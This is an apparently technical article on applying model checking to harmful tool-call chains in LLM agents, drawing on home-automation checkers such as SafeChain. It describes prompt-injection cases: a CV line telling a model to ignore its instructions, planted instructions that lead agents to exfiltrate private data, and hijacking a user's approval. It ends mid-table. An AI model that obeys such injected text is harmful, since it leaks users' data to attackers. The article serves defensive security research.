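# Model checking for harmful chains of tool calls in LLM agents

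## Automation rules, tool-using agents and model checking

Model checking verifies a system by searching every state that a finite description of it can reach. Computer scientists developed it in the early 1980s, at first for hardware and communication protocols. Security researchers later applied it to home automation, where rules that are harmless individually can together allow a break-in or a privacy leak. Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, raise a similar problem, because a sequence of calls may be harmful even if each call is acceptable on its own.

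Two automation rules show how such a combination arises. Both were on the public website of IFTTT, a service that links devices and online accounts, in April 2018. One turns an e-mail into an event in Google Calendar. The other sends a recurring payment through Square Cash when an event added to the calendar matches a given format. If someone switches on both, almost anyone who can e-mail them can collect money from them by wording a message to produce a matching event. Hsu, Chiang and Hsiao (2019) identified the pair in *SAFECHAIN* while looking for rules that cause problems when combined. They could not see which rules any one person was using, so the pair shows what the public rules allow but is not evidence that a theft took place.

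### Trigger-action rules

Both are trigger-action rules, which have the form "if this condition holds, do that". The user writes a rule once, or adopts one that somebody else has published, and the service then watches for the condition and carries out the action without asking. By 2015, according to figures that Hsu and colleagues cite, IFTTT's users had created more than 19 million rules, and the service was executing rules 600 million times a month.

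Two rules form a chain when the action of one makes the condition of the other true. This can happen unintentionally, since different members of a household may have added the rules in different years and neither rule refers to the other. A harmful chain is a sequence of rule firings or tool calls that are each acceptable alone but together break a security policy.

Automation rules can cause two kinds of damage, privilege escalation and data leakage. The rule "if someone is home, turn on the light" allows both. An attacker who can fake the occupancy sensor's reading can also control the light. This is privilege escalation, which means causing an effect without permission to cause it. An attacker who can only watch the window can learn whether anyone is home, which is data leakage.

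### Agents, tools and permissions

An LLM agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model reads a request, chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses again, until it has met the goal, refused or used up its budget. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads a record or sends a message. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using only three tools, which list events, change an event and send an e-mail. The user enters an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and e-mails the user's colleagues, revealing details of the appointment. No attacker was involved, and the agent had permission for every call it made.

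Permissions of this sort apply to one tool at a time, but an agent that may call a tool can also use whatever authority the tool needs to do its work. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) makes this point using a test environment of ten real tool servers, which together offered 122 tools that touch cloud infrastructure, databases or personal data. A yes-or-no permission for each tool determines whether the agent may send e-mail, but it can't limit which text the agent sends, which file the text comes from or which address it goes to.

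The servers in that test used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools from many providers. A provider's server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs. The agent's software fetches the list, presents it to the model and forwards the model's calls. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that its main development kits were downloaded nearly half a billion times a month. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own understanding of the context. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but many developers let their agents act with little oversight, and Doshi and colleagues point out that people stop reading confirmation requests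 when they get them constantly.

MCP makes it easy to combine tools that nobody has examined together. Users routinely connect several servers in one session, and Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on how servers describe their tools, concludes that risk is a property of the session, not of any single server. For example, whether a tool that searches e-mail is dangerous depends on what else the agent can do. The post borrows a test from the programmer Simon Willison, who calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages out the "lethal trifecta". Servers can attach hints to their tools, for instance that a tool is read-only. These hints may be deliberately false, so clients have to treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server.

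Claude, ChatGPT and other assistants can now use IFTTT's more than 1,000 services through MCP, either to run an action directly or to create a new rule. An agent that adds a calendar event may therefore trigger a payment rule that is not in its list of tools.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The calendar leak was an accident, but outsiders can cause similar failures on purpose by prompt injection, which means placing text in data the agent will read so that the model follows it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate whose only access to the system is through a submitted CV hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

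David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to warn against equating prompt injection with SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field. Programmers can prevent this by passing the input to the database separately, so that the database engine never treats it as a command. A language model, however, receives instructions and data as one sequence of text, from which it predicts the next piece. Training and filtering can make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that anyone will eliminate the risk. He advises designers to plan for an attacker who has direct access to every tool the agent can use.

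He prefers the comparison with the confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use its authority on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given Tymshare's compiler permission to write to its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had the right to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing information.

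Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its licence and its user, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. He also observed that the code that wrote the debugging file was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when they added the licence, an observation that applies to every harmful chain. His remedy was to give the compiler a token for each file that both identifies the file and authorises writing to it. An agent that reads a stranger's e-mail while holding its owner's payment tool is in the compiler's position, except that the stranger's text can influence which tool the agent calls next. This is why David C describes language models as "inherently confusable".

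### Model checking with three states

Even if an LLM's reading of text cannot be made reliable, one can still analyze what any sequence of its tool calls could do. Model checking can do this if the system can be described as a finite model, with a finite set of states, an initial state, and the permitted steps between states.

A model of the two IFTTT rules needs three states. In the initial state, s0, the calendar holds nothing from outsiders and no outsider has received money. In s1, the calendar holds an event in the payment format that came from an outsider's e-mail. In s2, the outsider has the money. The e-mail rule allows the step from s0 to s1, and the payment rule allows the step from s1 to s2. Each state also has a step back to itself, for the times when nothing happens.

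The next step is to write the policy, here "no outsider receives a payment", for the model checker in a temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. One common choice is computation tree logic (CTL), which Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) explain in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*. Each CTL operator has two parts. The first letter is A for "in all futures" or E for "in some future", and the second gives the time, such as G for "always" or F for "at some point". AG p thus means that p holds in every reachable state, and the payment policy becomes AG ¬paid, where ¬ means "not".

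To test the formula, the checker starts with the set {s0} and adds every state one step away, which gives {s0, s1}. Repeating this gives {s0, s1, s2}. A third round adds nothing, so the search is complete. The formula fails at s2, and the checker returns the trace s0, s1, s2 as a counterexample, which shows step by step how the policy breaks. The search always ends because the number of states is finite. If it finds no forbidden state, the policy holds in the model for sequences of any length. This is a reachability problem, since AG p is false exactly when EF ¬p is true, meaning that some sequence of steps leads to a state where p fails.

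The usual obstacle is the number of states. A system described by n yes-or-no facts can have 2ⁿ states, so ten facts give 1,024 and thirty give more than a billion. The time needed to check a CTL formula is proportional to the number of states and steps, so it can also grow exponentially with the number of facts. Compact ways of representing whole sets of states have helped a great deal, and Clarke and colleagues report checks of some systems with more than 10¹²⁰ states. An alternative that needs less computation is bounded search, which examines all traces up to a fixed length and leaves longer ones unchecked. Doshi and colleagues ran this kind of check on a formal model of their agent framework. Without a policy in force, it quickly found traces in which private data reached an outside e-mail.

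A checker can raise a false alarm about the real system or miss a harmful chain. Suppose the payment rule responds only to events the owner typed in, but the model does not record who wrote an event. The checker will still return s0, s1, s2, which is a false alarm because the real accounts cannot follow that sequence. Now suppose the e-mail rule is active, but the person building the model overlooked it. The only step from s0 then leads back to s0, so the checker finds AG ¬paid true even though the attacker still gets the money. Missing a chain is the worse error for security because it gives the owner false assurance that the accounts are safe.

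False alarms often come from merging states to save space. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues illustrate this in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* with a traffic light that runs from red to green to yellow and back to red. If green and yellow are merged into one state, "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself. The merged light can then stay at "go" forever, so the checker reports that it may never return to red, which is untrue of the real light. But every step of the real light still has a counterpart in the merged one, so a property that holds on all paths of the merged light also holds for the real one. A model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, is called an over-approximation. Checking it for such properties can raise false alarms but won't miss a violation in the behaviour the model covers.

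Exhaustive checking finds every hidden threat in the model of a house and raises no false alarms about it, but this holds for the house itself only as far as the model matches it. Hsu and colleagues omit this qualification at one point, but concede elsewhere in the same paper that an inaccurate model can lead to both missed threats and false alarms.

### From rules to tool calls

In the analogy with agents, a tool call takes the place of a rule firing, and the state of the environment (mailboxes, files, calendar entries and what the agent has read so far) takes the place of the state of the devices. The attacker controls a piece of text instead of a hacked sensor. Agent security research has also developed its own version of the harmful chain. *AGATE* (2026), which presents a runtime defence for agents, defines a compositional attack as one in which the individual operations can be legitimate,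 and their order, arguments and authorisation determine whether a protected boundary is breached.

Researchers have begun applying model checking to LLM agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that model checking is the most common algorithmic basis for verifying agents. *CaMeLoT* (2026) runs an existing model checker on an agent's plan before the agent carries it out.

The analogy between automation rules and agents first fails in how actions are chosen. A rule fires whenever its condition is true and performs the action its author wrote down, whereas an agent picks both the tool and the arguments at run time. *ChainFuzzer* (2026), which tests agents for faults that span several tools, notes that the sequence of calls can differ between runs even when the inputs are similar. The crafted e-mail of 2018 would work every time against the two rules, but against an agent with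 a calendar tool and a payment tool it might work once in fifty attempts, or only in one particular wording.

A model checker can represent an agent's choices by giving each state one outgoing step for every call the agent can make, but this doesn't show how likely each step is. Some logics attach probabilities to paths, but somebody has to supply the numbers, and an attacker who rewrites a malicious e-mail after each failure will change them. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) recommends assuming that the language model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This seems right for an attacker who can write as often as they like, but the checker will then report chains that the agent would never complete in practice, and the owner has to sort through them. A model built only from observed calls would give a shorter report but miss some harmful chains.

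The value of model checking for agents therefore depends on which harmful chains of tool calls it would catch, and on where a finite model of an agent fails to match what the agent and its surroundings can do.

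## How a model checker finds harmful chains of automation rules

The payment example has three states, few enough to draw by hand. A house with ten devices and a dozen rules can have tens of thousands of states, so a program has to build the model as well as search it. Hsu and colleagues developed SafeChain to do this for trigger-action rules. Its inputs are the devices in the house, the rules that connect them, a list of the devices an attacker may control, and the owner's security policies. It translates these into the language of NuSMV, an open-source model checker, and shows the owner any counterexample that NuSMV returns.

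### From rules to states and steps

SafeChain describes each device by its attributes. A lock has an attribute with the values LOCKED and UNLOCKED, and a thermometer has one that holds a temperature. Rules can read any attribute, but they can set only those of devices that act, such as lamps and locks. Each rule pairs a condition on some attributes with new values for others. A state of the model consists of one value for every attribute in the house, and the search starts from the house's current state.

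The model moves in rounds, because Hsu and colleagues assume that the automation service polls its devices at regular intervals and then carries out every rule whose condition is true. In each round, every attribute gets its next value from the first of these cases that applies:

- If an active attacker controls the device, the attribute can take any value the device allows.
- If the device is a sensor, the attribute can take any value in the range that SafeChain predicts for the next short period.
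- If a rule whose condition is true sets the attribute, the attribute takes the value in the rule.
- Otherwise the attribute keeps its value.

Conditions refer to the current state and new values appear in the next, so a chain of three rules takes three rounds to run. The attacker and sensor cases allow several next values, and the model has a separate step for each. In every round, the checker tries every reading a hacked GPS unit could report, together with every setting of the other hacked devices, so nobody has to guess what an attacker would do.

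The attacker in this model knows all the owner's rules and can read or change a compromised device at any time, but can't directly control the other devices or the automation service. Public databases of device vulnerabilities can supply the list of compromised devices. Or the owner can name the devices that most need protection, and SafeChain then treats all the others as compromised.

The owner writes a policy by joining device states with "and", "or" and "not". For example, SafeChain turns the policy "the door must not be unlocked while the camera is off" into the CTL formula AG(lock = LOCKED ∨ camera = ON), where ∨ means "or". To check for privilege escalation, SafeChain then determines whether the model can reach a state that violates the formula. To check for data leakage, it has to compare two possible histories of the house, so it runs two copies of the model side by side.

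### A break-in at the front door

Hsu and colleagues illustrate the method with a house whose owner wants the camera to record everyone who enters or leaves. Five rules control the front door.

| Rule | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The car is at home (location = 0) | Turn on the outside light and the camera |
| R2 | The camera is on | Unlock the door |
| R3 | The car is away (location ≠ 0) | Lock the door |
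| R4 | The door is locked | Turn off the outside light |
| R5 | The outside light is off | Turn off the camera |

When the owner drives home, R1 starts the camera before R2 unlocks the door. When the owner leaves, R3 locks the door, R4 turns off the light and R5 stops the camera. The camera is therefore supposed to be on whenever the door is unlocked.

Suppose an attacker can falsify the car's GPS reading and the state of the outside lightbulb. The attacker makes the car appear to be at home, waits for the door to unlock, and then makes the light appear to be off.

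In some states, however, two rules conflict. If the car is at home and the light is off, R1 turns the camera on and R5 turns it off. Hsu and colleagues assume that the automation service resolves conflicts, for example by an order of precedence, but they don't specify an order for this house. The run below assumes that R5 takes precedence over R1.

| Round | Car (reported) | Light (reported) | Camera | Door | What happened |
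|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Away | Off | Off | Locked | The owner is out |
| 1 | Home | On | Off | Locked | The attacker falsifies both readings |
| 2 | Home | On | On | Locked | R1 turns on the camera |
| 3 | Home | Off | On | Unlocked | R2 unlocks the door, and the attacker reports the light as off |
| 4 | Home | Off | Off | Unlocked | R5 turns off the camera |

The policy fails in round 4, although the attacker never had access to the lock or the camera. The attacker could succeed one round sooner by reporting the light as off in round 2, because R2 and R5 would then act together.

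If R1 wins over R5 instead, the attack can fail. R3 has to win over R2 in any case, since otherwise the door would stay unlocked after the owner leaves, with the camera still on. With both priorities, the door can be unlocked after a round only if the car appeared to be at home at the start of that round, and in that case R1 also turns the camera on. No sequence of false readings can leave the door unlocked with the camera off, so the same five rules satisfy the policy.

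The timing of rules also matters. In *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, Wang, Datta and colleagues describe IFTTT's triggers as events, such as a temperature dropping below a threshold. Such a service would run R1 once, when the car appears to arrive, and later run R5 alone, when the light appears to go off. The two rules would never conflict, so the attack would work whichever rule took precedence. A checker that treats a trigger as a lasting condition could therefore wrongly report that this house is safe.

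An exhaustive search can also find failures that involve no attacker. Suppose R5 takes priority over R1, and the owner drives off but turns back almost immediately. The car could arrive after R4 turns off the light but before R5 turns off the camera. In the next round, R2 unlocks the door because the camera was on, and R5 turns off the camera because the light was off. The camera comes back on one round later if R1 has turned on the light in the meantime. Few people would notice this failure by reading the rules. A brief GPS error could also cause it.

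Once the owner has a counterexample, changing one rule in the chain is enough to stop that attack. SafeChain displays the trace and asks the owner to confirm a vulnerable rule before that rule runs. Asking about every suspicious rule would defeat the purpose of automation, so ideally the system would find the smallest set of rules whose confirmation would break every chain. Hsu and colleagues leave this to future work, partly because NuSMV returns only one counterexample at a time.

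### Reducing the number of states

The complete example house has twelve rules and ten attributes. Eight attributes have two values each. The other two have eleven each: location, which runs from 0 to 10, and temperature, whose expected range in SafeChain is 23 to 33 degrees. The house therefore has 2⁸ × 11 × 11, or 30,976, possible states, not counting whether the attacker is active. SafeChain removes most of them before NuSMV starts, using two methods that Hsu and colleagues call grouping and pruning.

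Grouping merges values that have the same effect on every rule. The house has three rules about temperature. One turns on a fan at 28 degrees or more, another turns on the air conditioner at 32 or more, and the last turns both off at 25 or less. The eleven temperatures therefore form four groups: 23 to 25, 26 to 27, 28 to 31, and 32 to 33. Location needs only two groups, home and away. No rule checks whether the fan or the air conditioner is on, so each of these needs only one value. After grouping, the house has 512 states.

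The traffic light example in the previous section showed that merging states can cause false alarms. Grouping avoids this because all the values in a group satisfy the same rule conditions and so lead to the same next states. The groups must also account for thresholds in the policy. If a policy mentioned temperatures above 30, the group from 28 to 31 would have to be split.

Pruning removes devices that cannot affect the policy. SafeChain draws a graph with an arrow from one attribute to another whenever a rule reads the first and sets the second. R5, for example, gives an arrow from the outside light to the camera. SafeChain starts at the attributes in the policy, the lock and the camera, and follows the arrows backwards. It reaches only the outside light and the car's location, so the television, the indoor light, the occupancy sensor and everything to do with temperature drop out, leaving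 only 16 states.

Hsu and colleagues contrast this with Salus, an earlier model checker for home automation, whose running time grew exponentially as its developers added irrelevant devices. Grouping and pruning take little computation, since the work grows only polynomially with the number of rules and attributes. But pruning is safe only if the graph contains every real influence, including physical effects that don't depend on a rule, such as a heater warming a thermometer.

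Pruning works well in a house because a typical rule connects only a few devices. It may help much less with an LLM agent, because any tool's result can influence the model's next call. A cautious graph would therefore have an arrow from every tool that returns data to every tool that changes something. An agent with four tools might be manageable without pruning, but one with the 122 tools of the privilege test described earlier probably would not be, unless its developers restrict which results can influence which calls.

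### How fast and how accurate SafeChain is

To test SafeChain's speed, Hsu and colleagues selected 42 device-related services from a public collection of 295,155 IFTTT rules and encoded them by hand. This gave them 4,161 rules, 190 attributes and about 2⁶⁵⁰ possible states. For each run, they drew a random set of rules, let the attacker control one attribute and checked a policy that is always true, such as "the lamp is on or the lamp is not on". This is the slow case, because a checker must visit every reachable state to confirm that a policy holds but can stop as soon as it finds a violation.

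SafeChain checked 300 rules in less than a second, averaged over 200 runs. Without grouping and pruning, the same check could take more than 15 minutes. (The paper's abstract gives 100 rules in under a second, but the experiments support the higher number.)

The test may still overstate SafeChain's speed. Each policy mentioned a single attribute, so pruning could discard everything that did not lead to it, and rules drawn at random from 42 services are probably less connected than rules that one household chose to work together. But the time rose only slightly when Hsu and colleagues put more attributes into the policy and used 500 rules.

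To test SafeChain's accuracy, Hsu and colleagues generated artificial chains of two to eight rules, in which each rule's action made the next rule's condition true. They hid each chain among 50 other rules, and SafeChain found it in all 1,000 runs. They then ran 1,000 tests with broken chains, in which each rule set an attribute to one value while the next rule required a different one. SafeChain correctly reported no attack in any of them. They repeated both experiments for data leakage and got the same results.

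These perfect scores are little evidence of how well SafeChain would work in real houses. The experiments assumed that the model of the surroundings and the list of compromised devices were accurate. Only a bug or a timeout could then cause an error, so the tests mainly show that SafeChain implements its own definitions correctly.

The broken chains do show an advantage of model checking over methods that take less computation but track only which device influences which and ignore the values. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a phone whose volume is 50 when its owner is at home and 100 elsewhere. Another rule makes the owner's wristband vibrate after a missed call if the volume is zero. A method that ignores values would warn that the wristband can reveal where the owner is, but a model checker would not, because the volume never reaches zero, so the wristband rule never runs.

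Hsu and colleagues also examined about 70 rules from a real house with 85 devices. One rule switches the house to "home" mode when a family member arrives, and another disarms the security cameras in that mode. A third sounds a siren when a door opens, unless the house is in "home" mode. Someone who could falsely trigger the presence sensor might therefore disarm the cameras and keep the siren from sounding. This is better evidence than the artificial chains because somebody lived with these rules, but the researchers only analyzed the rules and did not test an attack on the house.

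### What other checkers found

Other groups have also built checkers for home automation, and some tested larger collections of real software. *IotSan* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2018) checks apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform. These small programs can contain more complicated logic than a single trigger-action rule. IotSan translates their code into the language of Spin, a widely used model checker. iRuler (Wang and colleagues) looks for faulty combinations of IFTTT rules. *IOTCOM* (Alhanahnah, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) analyses SmartThings apps and IFTTT rules together, using Alloy, a tool that searches for counterexamples up to a fixed size. The oldest of these systems, *SIFT* (Liang, Karlsson and colleagues, 2015), is a programming platform designed to detect conflicts and policy violations within and between apps.

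| System | Researchers | What they checked | Main result | Confirmation on real devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | Hsu and colleagues | Artificial chains of 2 to 8 rules | Found every chain, with no false alarms | None |
| IotSan | Nguyen and colleagues | 150 apps in 76 configurations | 147 violations | None reported |
| iRuler | Wang and colleagues | Artificial households built from public IFTTT rules | 66% had at least one potential flaw | None |
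| IoTCOM | Alhanahnah and colleagues | 3,732 apps and rules in 622 bundles | 2,883 violations | None, but a simulator reproduced 17 of 18 cases |
| SIFT | Liang and colleagues | An office deployment and data from a commercial platform | Detection of conflicts and policy violations | None reported |

#### Limits on the search

SafeChain can search until no new states appear, but the other systems stop earlier. SIFT turns the rules into a looping program. Hsu and colleagues explain that SIFT examines only a fixed number of repetitions of the loop. If it examined two rounds of the front-door example, it would find nothing, because the shortest attack takes three. iRuler also limits its search depth, for instance to 15 steps.

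IotSan limits the number of outside events, such as a motion reading or a change in temperature. Nguyen and colleagues measured how checking time grows with that number, using five related apps and ten devices that violated no policy. Six events took 6.61 seconds to check. Each additional event up to the tenth multiplied the time by between seven and eight, a growth called state explosion. Ten events took almost six hours, and eleven took more than 23 hours.

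Those times depend on a simplification. When one event sets off several apps, their actions can happen in many orders. Nguyen and colleagues first tried to check all the orders. With only two apps and seven devices, checking three events took 139 minutes, and they stopped the four-event check after a week. They then had IotSan finish all the consequences of one event before starting the next, and checking seven events took 16.3 seconds. Both versions found the same violations in several small systems. In a larger system, the faster version could still miss a violation that occurs only when two events overlap.

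IotSan also saves memory by storing a short code for each state instead of the state itself. Occasionally two states share a code, so Spin skips the second and may never reach the states beyond it. A clean result from IotSan is therefore weaker evidence of safety than one from a complete search. Even with these savings, IotSan could handle only about 30 apps at once.

Whether these limits matter in practice depends on how long harmful chains are. Most of the loops that Wang and colleagues found contained two or three rules, though the longest had nine. Their households were artificial, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a short search would catch many of the problems and miss some of the least obvious ones.

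#### Where the model comes from

The longest chain IotSan found involved four apps. When the lights went off at night, an app called Good Night changed the mode of the house, which caused another app, Unlock Door, to unlock the main door while people slept. Unlock Door's description suggests that it does this only when the user asks, but its code also unlocks the door whenever the mode changes. IotSan found the problem because it analyzed the code.

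Wang and colleagues didn't have that option because the code behind IFTTT's services isn't public, so they had to work out from short text descriptions whether an action could set off a trigger of the same service. Assuming that every action could set off every trigger gave 6,637 links, many of them false. Locking a door, for example, does not raise the humidity, even if the same service handles both. They labelled the links by hand for 512 services and trained a classifier to recognise the true ones. It removed 72% of the false links but also rejected 9.2% of the true ones.

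iRuler would miss any chain that depended on a rejected link. An agent's tools present the same difficulty. Their MCP descriptions are often the only information a user has, and a model based on them would omit whatever the descriptions leave out.

#### What the numbers count

The totals in the table can't be compared directly, because the researchers counted different things. Nguyen and colleagues checked 45 properties, including that no device should receive contradictory or repeated commands. Of the 147 violations they found, 49 were contradictory or repeated commands, 86 were unsafe physical states, and 12 occurred only when a device or its connection failed. An owner would care about all of these, but most are not attacks.

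Confusing software also caused many of the violations. Nguyen and colleagues configured six groups of apps themselves and asked seven student volunteers to configure ten more each, for a total of 76 configurations. The volunteers' configurations produced 97 of the violations. One app could control either a heater or an air conditioner, but five of the seven volunteers thought it needed both, so their settings would have turned on both machines in hot weather.

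The 66% that Wang and colleagues report is the share of their artificial households with at least one potential flaw. They too lacked data on individual users' rules, so they assembled households of 2 to 60 rules and made popular rules more likely to appear. The most common flaw was duplication, in which the same action can happen twice, which could be serious for a payment but is usually a nuisance. In another case, one rule would phone the user about each new appointment and a second would create an appointment after each missed call, so each missed call would lead to another appointment and another call.

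Wang and colleagues also assumed that an action would set off a trigger whenever it could, because they couldn't see the extra conditions that people who write rules attach to them. They acknowledge that real households may not have the flaws they found. The 66% is best read as a sign that IFTTT's rules can often combine badly, not as the proportion of homes at risk.

The number of violations that Alhanahnah and colleagues report is even harder to interpret. One of their seven categories, among the most common, covers any case in which one rule's action can trigger another rule. Yet they describe such connections as a core feature of home automation and often intentional. Violations of their more specific safety policies are more informative. In 450 of the 621 bundles they successfully analysed, the apps violated at least one such policy, for example by unlocking a door when nobody was home.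 But they had grouped the apps at random, so these bundles were not real households either.

They also checked 30 bundles by hand, which gives the best available estimate of accuracy on real rules. IoTCOM found 94.92% of the problems they identified, but only 47.86% of its reports were correct. The rest were false alarms, often because the model treated different things as the same. In one case, IoTCOM reported that a weather alert would set itself off endlessly, because the model represented every phone notification the same way. The actual rule responded only to notifications from one weather service.

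SafeChain got its perfect score on rules that Hsu and colleagues had generated, which fitted its model exactly. Alhanahnah and colleagues' system also searches its model systematically, but they had to extract that model from software that other people had written, and most of the false alarms came from that extraction. An agent's tools would require the same work, and a tool that can send any message to any address is harder to represent than a phone notification.

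Alhanahnah and colleagues also compared IoTCOM with IotSan on a set of test cases with known problems. IoTCOM found 15 of 16, and IotSan found 4. Reliability partly explains the difference, since IotSan crashed or failed to produce a model in five of the cases it missed. Alhanahnah and colleagues also wrote three of the test bundles to include physical effects that IotSan does not model.

#### Tests outside the model

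None of these groups reports running a predicted chain on the devices in a real home. Hsu and colleagues built a small test home from hobby electronics to run their software, but they tested its accuracy only on artificial rules. Wang and colleagues explain that they couldn't buy and set up the devices for hundreds of services. Liang and colleagues deployed SIFT in an office, which is closer to everyday use, but the results they highlight don't include a predicted violation that they reproduced there.

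Alhanahnah and colleagues came closest, by running 18 combinations of SmartThings apps in a simulator with virtual devices. The predicted conflict occurred in 17, and the other combination included an app that the simulator couldn't handle. They had selected combinations that the simulator could test, mainly pairs of apps that send opposite commands to one device, so the success rate may not apply to longer chains. But the simulator ran the apps' actual code, so this is the only one of the five studies that checked a sample of its predictions against something other than the model or the researchers' own reading of the rules.

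## Describing an agent and its tools as a finite model

The steps in SafeChain's model of a house come directly from the owner's rules. An agent has no such rules, and its next call depends on a language model with billions of parameters, which nobody knows how to translate into the input language of a model checker. Researchers therefore leave the language model's reasoning out of the finite model and describe only what its calls can do.

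### The language model as an untrusted proposer

This approach treats the language model as an untrusted proposer that may make any well-formed call at any step. A call is well formed if it names one of the agent's tools and its arguments fit that tool's schema. The finite model has a step for every such call in every state, just as SafeChain has a step for every reading a hacked sensor could report. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses this encoding in SLED, which checks agent defences without running a language model. AgentVerify, a system covered in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, similarly places the LLM inside a finite-state machine as an oracle whose answers are not predicted.

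A tool's schema may accept any text as an argument, which allows infinitely many calls. To keep the model finite, the modeler has to group arguments into a few classes that matter for security, such as e-mail addresses inside and outside the company.

The main benefit is that the result doesn't depend on which LLM the agent uses. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) shows how much the choice of LLM can affect tests on real agents. The researchers planted instructions in outside content, telling the agent to fetch private data with one tool and send it out with another. They tried three prompts in five client programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 leaked nothing in 75 trials each, while DeepSeek R1 leaked data in most of its trials. The same tools would have seemed safe in a test with GPT-5 and unsafe in a test with DeepSeek R1, and replacing the LLM would make either result obsolete. Even 75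 failed attacks don't rule out success for an attacker who keeps rewording the message.

A finite model with an untrusted proposer over-approximates the agent's choices. It allows every call a real LLM could make, so every real sequence of calls has a counterpart in it. If the search finds no forbidden state, no LLM can reach one with these tools, however badly an attacker has manipulated it. This guarantee covers only the choice of calls, so the search can still miss a harmful chain if the finite model gives the wrong effect for a tool.

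The drawback of this kind of model is that it leads to false alarms. *Parasites in the Toolchain* includes ten chains of three tools, each tried ten times in the coding program Cursor. A chain that fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an e-mail leaked data eight times. Another chain, which scraped a web page, read entries from a project board and created a folder in a music collection, failed all ten times, apparently because the tools were so unrelated that the LLM wasn't easily led from one to the next. A checker would report both chains in the same way. Ten failures are weak evidence that the second chain is impossible, so reporting it is defensible, but an agent with many tools could have a great many chains like it.

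The check also can't show that an agent is useful. An agent that refuses every call satisfies both policies, so its developers have to test separately whether it still does its job.

### What the finite model has to record

An LLM bases its next call on the whole transcript of prompts, calls and results, which can grow without limit. The finite model replaces the transcript with a few yes-or-no facts, a technique called predicate abstraction. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses four facts to describe a file-system agent: whether it is in a protected directory, whether it can write, whether it has confirmation for a change, and whether it has already made a destructive call.

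For privilege escalation and data leakage, the state needs to cover:

- labels on what the agent has read, such as private or untrusted
- permissions that the agent holds or that somebody has granted it during the task
- effects that have already happened, such as sharing a folder
- earlier calls, if the policy depends on their order or number

A finite model may need to record more about a permission than whether it was granted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of a user, Alice, who approves a reply before her agent sends it. Her approval permits the next message, whatever it contains. If the LLM follows an injected instruction after she approves but before the reply goes out, it can use her approval to send private data instead. This doesn't violate the policy "no message without approval", so a finite model will miss the attack if it records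 only that Alice approved a message, and not which message she approved.

The result can also depend on how events are recorded. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) considers a policy that forbids acquiring a resource twice without a release in between. An agent acquires a resource and hands it to a sub-agent. Depending on the recording method, the agent's release may appear before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes. The first order satisfies the policy and the second violates it, although the run was the same. Developers therefore have to settle on a recording method before they start checking.

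Each tool needs a precondition, which determines when a call can succeed, and an effect, which determines how the facts change. It also needs labels for the data it returns and the places it can send data. *ToolGate* (2026) attaches a precondition and a postcondition to every tool and uses them in an argument by induction. If the first state is safe and each permitted call leads from a safe state to another safe state, then every state the agent reaches is safe. The argument depends on every tool behaving as its conditions describe.

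#### Where the information comes from

Tool schemas provide only part of the information a finite model needs. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) counts the fields in 1,856 MCP tools. Every tool has an input schema, so a program can work out which calls are well formed. But only 234 have an output schema, and only 325 have annotations, the field for hints such as "read-only". About 65% of the descriptions cover just the tool's basic function, and only 7% include any security information.

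Another way to label tools is to infer the labels from their descriptions. *Parasites in the Toolchain* used an LLM, followed by a manual check, to find which of 12,230 tools bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. 5,666 tools seemed to have at least one of these capabilities, but live tests confirmed only 1,062. Some of the other labels were presumably wrong, but a tool might also fail a live test because it needs an account or service that the testers didn't have. A cautious finite model should therefore keep a label unless there is a specific reason to remove it.

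A tool's code is better evidence of what it does than its description. MCP-BiFlow, the analyser presented in *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), finds the code that handles each tool, then traces data from the agent's request to sensitive operations, and from outside or internal sources to the tool's output. This can reveal that a tool returns text written by strangers even if its description doesn't mention it. But the analysis requires the server's code, which a company that runs a hosted service may not publish. Logs are easier to obtain, but they only show what a tool has done so far.

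Some facts aren't in any of these sources. A ticketing tool's schema won't include the fact that anyone on the internet can open a ticket, so the company has to add that itself. If nobody knows what a tool does, it is safest to assume that it can return both untrusted and private data, and that it can send data anywhere. The finite model then remains an over-approximation, but it will produce more false alarms.

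### A support agent with four tools

Suppose a company has an agent that answers customers' support tickets, and anyone can open a ticket. The agent's finite model uses four true-or-false variables. U means the agent has read untrusted text, P means it has read private data, E means an escalation has occurred, and L means a leak has occurred. All four start false, and once a variable becomes true it stays true.

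| Tool | What it does | Effect in the finite model |
|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | Returns the text of a ticket | Sets U |
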